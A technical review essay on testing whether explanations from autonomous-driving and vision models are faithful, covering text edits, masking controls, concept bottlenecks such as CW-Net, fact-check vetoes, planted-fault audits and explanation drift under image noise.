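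*CausalDriveBench* includes one direct test on a single scene. Replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts prescribing incompatible actions did not change its trajectory. The KAIST researchers found a clear average effect for the same model over hundreds of driving events, so the text may affect its trajectory only in some scenes.

A masking experiment shows why control edits are essential. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five small VLMs on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They then masked parts of the frames before the collision and counted how often the decision changed. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the object that caused the accident was masked, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was masked, and 45.8% when a patch of background was masked. Without the last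 two figures, the first would look like good evidence that the model was responding to the cause. Human participants changed their decisions far more often when the cause was hidden.

Most of the other models showed the same pattern. InternVL2-2B was slightly more selective, at 40.8% for the cause and 36.7% for irrelevant objects. The rates for background patches were high enough that the models may have been reacting to the masks themselves, or their decisions may already have been unstable. Running the unedited video several times would help distinguish these explanations.

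Oh and Lee also trained versions of the models to write counterfactual reasoning before deciding, such as "without this vehicle, the accident would not have happened". This made the models more cautious but did not make their decisions depend more on the real cause. On ordinary videos with no accident, the Qwen model chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases, compared with 25% without the extra reasoning. The models had at most seven billion parameters, and Oh and Lee do not claim that the result extends to closed or specialised models.

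### Explanations that help an observer predict

There is also evidence in favour of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their test, a language model judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will judge a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

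$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct guesses and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has removed nine of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 0.30.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with average scores between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

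That advantage was small. For the Qwen 3 models, the score was 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with another model's, and the other families showed gaps of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. An outside explainer therefore provided around nine-tenths of the benefit without any access to the model's internal state. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use an outside explainer to predict a system's behaviour. However, a good score on this test is weak evidence that an explainer has read the system's internal state, since a sensible guess about the usual reasons does nearly as well.

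The averages include some bad failures, with between 5% and 15% of the explanations leading all five predictors to the wrong guess. One concerned a dilemma in which a car must either continue into one group of pedestrians or swerve into another. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it swerved. Explanations were least useful in these dilemmas, with an average score of 6.0%, and most useful in the diabetes prediction task, at 42.8%.

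These findings do not conflict with the text edits in the KAIST study. AutoVLA's text predicts its direction well even though changing the text hardly changes that direction, so the model might do well in an observer test while failing a test that edits the text. The positive result may not carry over to driving, because Mayne and colleagues worked with short written profiles that listed every relevant fact, and a street scene contains far more that could matter. They also caution that an average may not be enough for safety-critical uses, which need guarantees about the worst cases.

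An auditor could run a version of the test on a pedestrian detector by showing one group of engineers some detections with the explainer's reasons and another group only the detections. Both groups would predict the detector's scores for new images with and without a zebra crossing, and the auditor would compare their accuracy. If the reasons mention legs when the detector relies on crossings, the engineers who read them should predict no better than the others and may predict worse.

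### Choosing between tests that disagree

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another even when neither test is faulty. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to three choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: what the explanation is supposed to claim, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results.

The explanation "because of the legs" can be a claim about sufficiency (the legs alone would keep the detector's score high) or comprehensiveness (the score would fall without them). If the explainer also gives the legs a number, that number could be a prediction of how far the score would fall, which needs a third test. The auditor must also choose what to replace the legs with, and that choice can change the result, as it does for heat maps.

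An average over all edits can hide failures concentrated in one driving condition. Suppose an explainer's reasons correctly predict the effect of 980 out of 1,000 edits, and all 20 failures involve pedestrians at night. The overall accuracy is 98%, but if only 40 of the edits were to night scenes, the reasons were wrong for half of those. An assessor deciding whether the car may drive at night needs the figure for night scenes.

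Shanklin and colleagues propose basing such choices on the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Because the notice explains why an application failed, they argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified rather than with an ideal customer. For a car that failed to brake, the equivalent comparison would be with the most similar scene in which it did brake. A comparison with an empty road in sunshine would turn up many differences unrelated to the failure.

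The purpose also affects how to treat causes that work together. Suppose rain and dark clothing together lower a pedestrian's score by 0.4 but have no effect separately, while a bin that hides the person's feet lowers it by 0.3. A method that divides joint effects equally gives rain and clothing 0.2 each, so it ranks the bin first. But making the detector robust to either rain or dark clothing would restore the full 0.4. Removing each cause from the failed case in turn ranks rain and clothing above the bin, so this method is more useful to an engineer looking for the best repair. Dividing joint effects suits someone who wants to account for the whole drop in the score without counting any of it twice.

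An accident investigator wants to know what happened on one occasion, so the natural test is to remove the cited object from the recorded scene, with controls. An assessor judging how a fleet will behave needs predictions for scenes the explainer has not covered, with separate results for night, rain and other conditions in which the cars will drive. A text-side test is suitable only if the developer claims that the written reasoning steers the car. Whichever test they use, auditors should settle the edits, controls and pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer whose explainer fails on one measure can report another on which it passes.

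## Systems in which the decision depends on the explanation

When an explainer is separate from the system that makes the decisions, auditors have to test it in many kinds of scenes, and passing those tests doesn't prove that its next explanation will be true. Developers can avoid some of this testing by building a machine that acts only on reasons people can read. The explanation is then a step in the decision, so it influences the action by design.

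### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build readable models for high-stakes uses instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. An explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

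An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them, because two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. Similarly, a simple model that detects legs could reproduce nearly all the outputs of a pedestrian detector that relies on zebra crossings.

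Rudin has a similar complaint about heat maps, which show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog. An engineer who uses an imperfect explainer to examine a faulty detector also has two models to debug.

Rudin calls the usual objection to readable models, that they are generally less accurate, a myth. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1%, and the team gained much more by reading the models and correcting the data. A three-rule list based on age, sex and prior offences predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. More generally, she argues that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is probably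 simple enough to read.

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, whereas a camera image is a grid of pixels. For images, Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the weighted similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. If a pedestrian detector of this kind relied on zebra crossings, one of its prototypes might be a patch of stripes, and an engineer could see it before the car was driven. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, and in a deep network the features at one spot depend on the surrounding pixels. A patch that appears to match a leg could match partly because of the stripes beside it.

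Rudin's argument is strongest against explainers that imitate a model or learn to write plausible reasons, and weaker against counterfactual tests. An auditor who removes a shadow from the images and finds that the car no longer brakes has measured the driving system itself. The result is limited to the scenes tested, but it doesn't depend on how well a second model imitates the first. Rudin also accepts that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, but she thinks the extra effort is justified when mistakes are serious.

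### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced a design that describes an image in named concepts before deciding anything:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c),$$

where $g$ estimates the concepts $c$ from the input $x$, and $f$ computes the output $y$ from $c$ alone. For the person at the kerb, $c$ might contain 0.95 for "legs visible" and 0.98 for "zebra crossing". A developer who didn't want the crossing to affect the detection could give that concept a weight of zero in $f$.

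People can also correct a concept and see the output change. With a model that graded knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections only help if people notice which concepts are wrong. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had 342 people distinguish two species of sparrow. One of the four groups had help from a model that used six visible features, whose values they could edit. Participants in this group changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones, and about a third of them never changed anything. They had no time limit, unlike a driver watching a display.

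### How CW-Net works

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, makes a planner's decisions depend on the explanation. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

The planner they started from generates candidate trajectories, computes internal features for them and gives each a score. CW-Net keeps the earlier layers and replaces the last one with two parts, a concept classifier $C$ and a new scoring layer $S$. In simplified form,

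$$c_k = C(h_k), \qquad s_k = S(c_k), \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k s_k,$$

where $h_k$ stands for the features the planner has computed for candidate $k$, $c_k$ for the concept values, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and $k^*$ for the path the car follows. The scoring layer receives nothing except the concepts. This is the reverse of RT-VLA, whose driving branch never receives the commentary.

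According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained CW-Net to reproduce the original planner's choices. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the study, reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1% in a comparison with leading planners.

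That figure shows that this planner, at least, can be readable without driving badly. But it is an average, so the new planner could still drive quite differently from the original in a few scenes. Strictly speaking, CW-Net's concepts explain the planner with the new layers. An auditor who used them to explain a car that still runs the original planner would be relying on the new planner to imitate the original closely, which is the problem Rudin describes.

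### The traffic cone and the cyclist

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one, and Tomov attributes this to the planner's past training data.

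Removing the cone was a counterfactual test that would have ruled out the driver's theory even without CW-Net. The display pointed to a better theory. CW-Net also makes that theory easy to test, because an engineer can set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every candidate and recompute the scores. If the planner then selects a candidate that drives on, that value caused the stop.

In the second test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing unsafe trajectories and that a backup system had been braking. MIT News describes the model as not properly configured to detect the cyclist, which could suggest a perception failure. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot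 flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* states more precisely that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists.

This is a very good result for an explanation. The car's behaviour looked right, and a narrator working from the video would probably have said that the planner stopped for the cyclist. However, the low value was informative only because the driver could see the cyclist. It also did not show that the backup system was braking, which was found through a separate investigation.

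In a third road test, with parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net that ran in parallel with the planner. Its concepts did not determine the car's path, so that test doesn't support the claim that the explanations are faithful by design. They dropped another case of phantom braking because the fault was in the part that generates the candidate trajectories, and CW-Net explains the choice among those candidates. If every candidate brakes, the car will brake whatever the concepts are.

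The two versions report different user studies. The preprint has one with 120 participants. The *Nature* paper has an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and a separate one that analysed 99 participants and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. According to The Rundown, the researchers found that the concepts helped people predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events in the 99-person study. A person drove the car in that study's public-road footage, so the planner's concepts did not cause the movements shown. According to the project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display.

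### What the concept names can prove

Kenny and his co-authors describe CW-Net as causally faithful. This is true of the units' numerical outputs, since they are the scoring layer's only input, but it doesn't establish that a unit named "approaching stopped vehicle" responds to stopped vehicles and to nothing else.

The preprint reports a precision of 23% and a recall of 77% for the concepts. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 scenes contain a concept. A classifier with those scores would find 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms in the other 9,900 scenes. Its output would still be useful, because the concept would be far more common among the detections than among all scenes. But when the display named the concept, the name would usually not match the labels for the scene.

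The explanation at the cone relied on the concept "stopped vehicle", which had a precision of only 20%. The planner may have represented a vehicle that wasn't there, or the unit may respond to a broader set of situations in which cars tend to stop, with "stopped vehicle" just the nearest label. Both possibilities fit the road test. To distinguish them, an auditor could show the planner many scenes in which cars stop for other reasons, such as a red light on an empty road, and check how often the unit is active.

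In the preprint, precision for cyclists was zero, as one would expect if the planner received no information about them. An engineer could therefore have suspected the blind spot from the validation results before anyone drove towards a bicycle.

These scores may not apply to the version in *Nature*. MIT News says the large training set makes the concepts accurate in many different settings, but The Rundown reports that the supplementary results still show classification errors.

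A correct name can also go with the wrong reason. Suppose the scoring layer is a weighted sum, so that candidate $a$ beats candidate $b$ by

$$s_a - s_b = \sum_j w_j\,(c_{a,j} - c_{b,j}),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of concept $j$. A concept with a high value for both candidates contributes almost nothing to the difference. Say that braking and driving on score 0.90 and 0.92 for "approaching stopped vehicle", with a weight of −2, and 0.10 and 0.30 for "close to cyclist", with a weight of −3. The stopped-vehicle concept gives braking an advantage of 0.04 and the cyclist concept gives it 0.60. A display that showed only the highest value would name the stopped vehicle, when the cyclist concept had decided the matter. The correct explanation is available from the same numbers, but the display has to compare the candidates to find it.

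A harder problem is that a concept's value can encode information beyond the concept it is named for. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that standard training rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. They trained a concept bottleneck model to recognise the shape of an object in computer-generated scenes. The colours of the floor and the wall were not among the model's concepts, but its internal values removed 18% of the uncertainty about them, beyond what the concepts revealed.

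Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty for information unrelated to the concepts. The strictest penalty reduced leakage to zero, but it also reduced accuracy at naming the shape from 100% to 30%. A milder penalty left 2.5% leakage and 100% accuracy, so a very small leak was enough to solve the task. With photographs of birds, the strictest penalty reduced accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

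The difference of less than 1% in CW-Net's driving performance could mean that the named concepts contain nearly everything the planner needs. It could also mean that small variations in their values pass on other information, so that 0.31 and 0.34 for "close to cyclist" lead to different choices for reasons unrelated to cyclists. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 before scoring would be a simple check. If the car then drove much worse, the exact values must matter, although some of what they convey could be legitimate information about confidence or distance.

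*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) splits the internal activity of an existing end-to-end planner into a sparse set of components, interprets them as concepts and links them to the scores of individual trajectories. Adjusting these concepts improved driving without retraining, which suggests that the planner uses them. CW-Net starts with named concepts and has to find units that match them, whereas this method starts with what the planner has learned and has to find suitable names. With either method, someone has to test whether the names fit the units or components they are given to.

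Even a perfect match would not explain the perception system. In the phantom-braking case, "approaching stopped vehicle" would correctly explain why the planner braked, but an engineer would still need D-RISE or a counterfactual test on the image to find out why the detector reported a vehicle. A concept bottleneck inside the detector might help, but CW-Net doesn't provide one.

### A fact check that can veto a path

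Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, give explanations a more limited kind of power over the car. Their planner, Drive-JEPA, stays frozen and proposes 32 paths for the next four seconds. A VLM looks at three front cameras and fills in a fact sheet with items such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to its stop line, the free distance ahead and the positions of other road users. A fixed set of rules then removes any path that contradicts the sheet, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light or going more than three metres beyond the free distance. The car follows the planner's favourite among the remaining paths:

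$$k^* = \arg\max_{k \in S(F)} s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the planner's own score for path $k$ and $S(F)$ is the set of paths that break none of the five rules, given the fact sheet $F$. If no path survives, the original choice stands.

Every intervention is therefore based on a stated fact, which is not true of the driving VLAs with weakly coupled text. To test whether the content of the facts improved the driving, Jain and colleagues used a matched control that intervened in the same frames as the fact check but switched to the planner's next-best path without consulting any facts. The table shows scores out of 100 on navhard, a set of difficult scenes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

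| Facts used | Score | Gain over planner alone | Gain over matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | | |
| Stated by the VLM | 43.6 | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact, from maps and annotations | 45.6 | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The VLM's facts improved the score, but the interval for the matched control just includes zero. Most of the estimated gain seems to come from the facts, and the result with exact facts makes that more believable, but 225 groups of scenes were too few to be sure.

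On real frames, the VLM missed about a third of the red lights, and in one case in five it described the road as clear when the car had to stop. When its facts changed the car's path, a simulator confirmed the stated reason only 40% of the time. Further training made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the gain on navhard fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. Average accuracy across all the facts is evidently a poor guide to how well the few that change a decision will work.

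Jain and colleagues also fed the facts to two learned components in place of the fixed rules. One, which re-ranked the paths, changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the facts were removed, so it was using them. But it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, and about half of its chosen paths contradicted the fact sheet. For an explanation to be faithful, its facts must therefore not only influence the decision but also push it in the direction a reader would expect. The fixed rules guarantee this, unlike the re-ranker. Both learned components were weak, however, and a better design might do well.

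The same facts lowered scores when the planner was already driving well. In a stronger version of the system, Jain and colleagues used only the stated free distance, as a limit on how far the car could go. This raised the score by 0.3 points on navhard, which is within the margin of error, and lowered it by 2.0 on navtest, a set of mostly ordinary scenes. Within navtest, the limit raised the score by 3.7 points on the 344 scenes where the original planner failed and lowered it by 2.1 on the rest. Facts from unrelated scenes helped about as much on those 344 scenes, so stopping sooner may have helped there whether or not the stated distance was right.

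### Comparing the costs

Suppose a VLM mistakes a shadow for a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the VLM only describes the scene and has no influence on the driving, the mistake puts a false sentence in a report. In the fact check, the rules remove every path longer than 33 metres. The car would normally cover 56 metres in four seconds, so it brakes unnecessarily. An auditor can trace the braking to the false statement within minutes, but the driver behind may already have hit the car.

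If the fact check misses a red light, it removes no paths, but the planner may well stop anyway. CW-Net's planner has no such fallback, because a concept it fails to detect cannot contribute to the score. On Motional's track, the backup braking system made up for this. A veto is therefore the safer way to introduce an unreliable explainer, but it explains less. On navhard, it changed the planner's choice in 1,221 of about 5,900 frames, and the choices in the rest remained as opaque as before.

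Some errors in an explanation are easier to find when the decision depends on it. For example, a false "stopped vehicle" explanation in CW-Net can make the car stop on a test track, where an engineer can see it happen. Ordinary driving tests therefore also test the explanations, but they only reveal errors large enough to change the car's chosen path.

However, these systems take more work to maintain than an outside explainer. If a concept has the wrong name or raises too many false alarms, retraining it changes how the car drives, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests. A VLM that vetoes paths must also finish in time to be useful, which Jain and colleagues did not test because theirs ran offline. An outside assessor without access to the planner's internals can't install CW-Net.

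The designs can also work together. CW-Net uses the planner's own features, so it shares the planner's blind spots. In the cyclist test, a person had to look through the windscreen to notice that something was missing. A separate VLM could do part of this checking on recorded drives, and engineers could review the clips where it reports a cyclist but CW-Net's "close to cyclist" output stays near zero.

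## Whether explanations help people find faults

An engineer can count a detector's errors without any explanation. Explanations are worth producing if they reveal faults that don't show up in the error count, such as a pedestrian detector's reliance on zebra crossings. To test this, researchers plant a known fault in a network, show people the explanations, and count how many notice the fault.

### Planted faults

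In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures with an added cue that indicated the correct class. In one set of hand X-rays, a hospital tag marked the children who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to the class associated with the cue.

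The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been told about possible false cues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Healthy model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
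|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept scores moved people who didn't know about the cue from recommending the faulty model to being undecided, but indecision would not necessarily stop a release. Only people who knew about the cue and had TCAV scores rejected the model. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has named, so it can confirm a suspicion about zebra crossings only if the user already has one.

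Heat maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On dog pictures that contained the tag, plain-gradient maps scored 0.71 for models that relied on it and 0.76 for models that ignored it. An engineer who saw a bright tag could not have told whether the model relied on it. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes a study of watermarked images, concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task.

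A heat map also can't highlight a cue that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on sheep pictures with a red square in one corner. When the classifier mislabeled a picture without the square, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. Similarly, if a detector misses a person because there is no zebra crossing, the map has no stripes to highlight. The engineer would have to look at the training data or compare the image with one that has a crossing.

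In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 false associations in a classifier, such as labelling a picture that contains a fork as a cicada. They tested 16 heat-map methods on images in which a pasted patch was known to cause the error, and most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did. They also tested nine tools that generate pictures to provoke a chosen output. Such tools can reveal a trigger that is absent from the test data. The researchers showed the generated pictures to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. No single tool helped them choose correctly more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Casper and colleagues add that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find.

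*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still detect unknown cues, and a 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that audits with explanations have repeatedly uncovered non-obvious faults in accurate models. But these successes don't show how many faults the auditors missed, which tests with planted faults can measure.

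### Letting a model run the experiments

In both user studies, people had to find faults by looking at pictures. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives this task to a language model. The agent, SAIA, proposes a cue that a vision model may rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and writes its conclusion as a sentence. It then checks the conclusion on new images, some with the cue and some without. If the vision model's scores don't differ enough between the two sets, SAIA runs more experiments. It usually finishes within two to four rounds.

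To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 models with known dependencies. Each combined an object detector with a second model that looked for a cue, and lowered the detector's score if the cue was absent. SAIA's sentences predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that did not check their conclusions. But when a language model compared the sentences with the true dependency, it chose SAIA's over a rival's only about 60% of the time, even when the dependency was strong.

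SAIA also examined YOLOv8, the family of detectors that Florez-Zela audited with heat maps, and reported that it relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The zebra-crossing example is therefore a fault reported in a real detector. However, the evidence comes from generated pictures, and those with and without a crossing may also differ in the person's pose or size. Real street scenes with only the crossing edited out would give stronger evidence.

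When a model needed two cues at once, SAIA found both in 80% of cases. When either cue was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. The test included only five models of each kind. An auditor could easily face the second kind, such as a detector that treats either a crossing or a traffic light as a sign of pedestrians. SAIA also did worse on dependencies that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that responds only when a man is wearing the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's learned associations limit which dependencies it tests.

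*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches inside a classifier instead of using generated images. It looks for features that contribute strongly to a class but rarely occur with it, and it identified graffiti as a cue for freight cars and bird feeders as a cue for hummingbirds. Both match earlier findings, which is reassuring about the method, but neither was a new discovery.

### From a set of errors to a sentence

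Another approach is to collect a detector's errors and describe what they have in common, as in "misses pedestrians at night near parked vans". The description covers when the detector fails but not what inside the network causes the failure. Writing it requires no access to the network, and anyone can test it by collecting new images that fit.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to follow one case from errors to a confirming test. They wrote a short program describing a car that cuts across a striped traffic island in front of the camera. The program randomly varied the weather, the time of day, and the car's model, colour and position. They ran SqueezeDet, an object detector for driving, on 950 images from the game. Because they knew the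 game's settings, they had a list of facts about the scene for each of the detector's successes and failures.

An algorithm then searched for combinations of facts that went with failure. Its best rule predicted failure when the car was a Pranger (a car model in the game), was no more than 8.84 metres away, and stood in a particular strip of the map. The researchers added these conditions to the program and generated 500 new images. The detector failed on 87.2% of them, compared with 34.7% in the original situation. This was surprising, since one would expect a detector to have more trouble with distant cars. A separate rule for successes also linked distance to better detection, with the success rate rising from 65.3% to 89.4% when the car was more than about 11 metres away.

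The new images confirm the combination of distance and model, but not the effect of each. To separate the two, an engineer would need images of nearby cars of other models and of more distant Prangers. The failure rules also missed most of the failures in a separate set of test images, and some rules matched none of them. In another situation, the best rule raised the failure rate from 10.4% to 57.3%, but an engineer could do little with it because it specified the models of three cars and narrow ranges for their paint colours.

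Real photographs don't come with a list of settings, so newer methods use language models and VLMs to supply the facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, had a language model propose descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the images. A VLM then judged how well each object $u$ fitted a description $h$:

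$$c_h(u) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the VLM's raw scores for answering yes and no. If the description identifies a real weakness, the detector should make more errors as $c_h(u)$ rises. The method sorts the objects by this value, fits a line to the errors within a sliding window, and keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. "Very distant cars" failed the check because the errors did not rise consistently, and there were too few cars behind trees to decide about them.

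Taking the steepest of many slopes makes it easy to get a pass by chance. However, a stricter version that used rank correlation and corrected for testing many descriptions worked about equally well.

The method produced 102 descriptions. About 74% of them matched a group of errors that experts had defined, and together they covered 90% of the experts' groups. HiBug2, an earlier method that combines tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded", produced 3,666 groups, of which 36% matched an expert group, and together they covered 71% of the experts' groups. The number of groups matters because someone has to read them. *HiBug2* (2025) reports between 2,014 and 4,808 error groups per detector in its own tests on cars and pedestrians. The comparison probably makes both methods look better than they are, because Zhang and colleagues removed every error outside the experts' groups from the test data.

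They also showed that a description of a fault can help fix it. Ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to bicycles partly hidden by a person raised it to 33.6.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses attributes that people choose beforehand to find groups of pedestrians in driving images on which models perform poorly. *VISLIX* (2025) presents a tool that lets experts edit the descriptions of a car detector's errors and test their own ideas, such as whether snow makes detection worse. One group of errors probably came from poor labels, in which case the fix would be to correct the data rather than the detector.

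In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify errors in the written reasoning of VLMs that answer driving questions. The nine error types include invented objects and overlooked turn signals. The model receives the correct answer along with the reasoning, so it can classify known errors but has not been shown to find unknown ones.

Methods that start from errors depend on the available images, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may miss kinds of failure that are rare in the data. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) starts from the risks and prompts a language model for 15 to 25 groups of images that matter for pedestrian detection in German cities, each with likely failures and a criterion for passing. A developer could then discover that the test data contain no pedestrians stepping out between parked vans at night, a gap that analysis of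 the recorded errors would not reveal.

### A changed explanation as a warning sign

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether changes in an explanation can signal a problem. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, then reran each scene once under each of eight disturbances: four levels of image noise, two levels of fog, a darker image and a brighter image. The written reasoning changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. The trajectory shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the reasoning changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

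These are not distances from the intended path. The researchers define the shift as

$$\|T_{\text{clean}} - T_{\text{disturbed}}\|_2 = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_{64}^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the two planned positions at step $i$. If every position moved by the same distance $d$, the result would be $8d$. A shift of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to about 2.7 metres per position, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The difference is still large enough to matter on a road.

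Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated any change of wording as an alarm and any shift above 5 metres (about 0.6 metres per position) as unsafe. The alarm caught 65% of the unsafe shifts and went off in 10% of the other cases. With the lightest noise, it caught 79%, with 4% false alarms. It worked worst with the heaviest noise, catching 63%, with 27% false alarms.

"Unsafe" is also too broad a label, because a different path isn't necessarily worse. Even with the heaviest noise, the average distance from the path the car actually took rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but increased that distance by just 0.05 metres. The alarm mostly shows that the plan has changed, and someone still has to establish whether the change is dangerous.

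An explanation can warn of a fault even if it is unfaithful. Noise alters the internal features that the network uses to produce both the text and the trajectory, so a change in one makes a change in the other more likely. This holds even if the text has little influence on the trajectory, as the KAIST researchers found when they edited Alpamayo-R1's reasoning. In one example from *Lost in Fog*, the model first wrote that it would keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but after the disturbance it wrote that no road user needed attention. The new statement was false, but the change showed that the model had lost track of the vehicle. Reading only the new statement would not have revealed this, because the model wrote as confidently about damaged images as about clean ones.

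In *When and How Severely* (2026), the same researchers found almost no correlation (−0.027) between the size of the change in wording and the size of the shift. They also report that 71% of the changed explanations kept the same type of action, and they call these surface rewrites. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Lost in Fog* that rewording was negligible, though some of the rewrites may have named a different object.

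Randomness in Alpamayo-R1 may explain why even a small rewording goes with a large shift. The model chooses its words partly at random and builds its trajectory from random noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj started both runs from the same random seed, but a text of a different length could use up a different number of random draws, and the trajectory could then start from different noise. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how much of the 21.8 metres comes from this randomness.

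A car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy image for comparison. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from consecutive frames instead, but have not tested this. The method may also work poorly with a separate narrator. Several VLMs in DriveBench gave much the same answers when the image was black, and a narrator that did this would give no warning when the camera failed.

### Robots that explain failures from their logs

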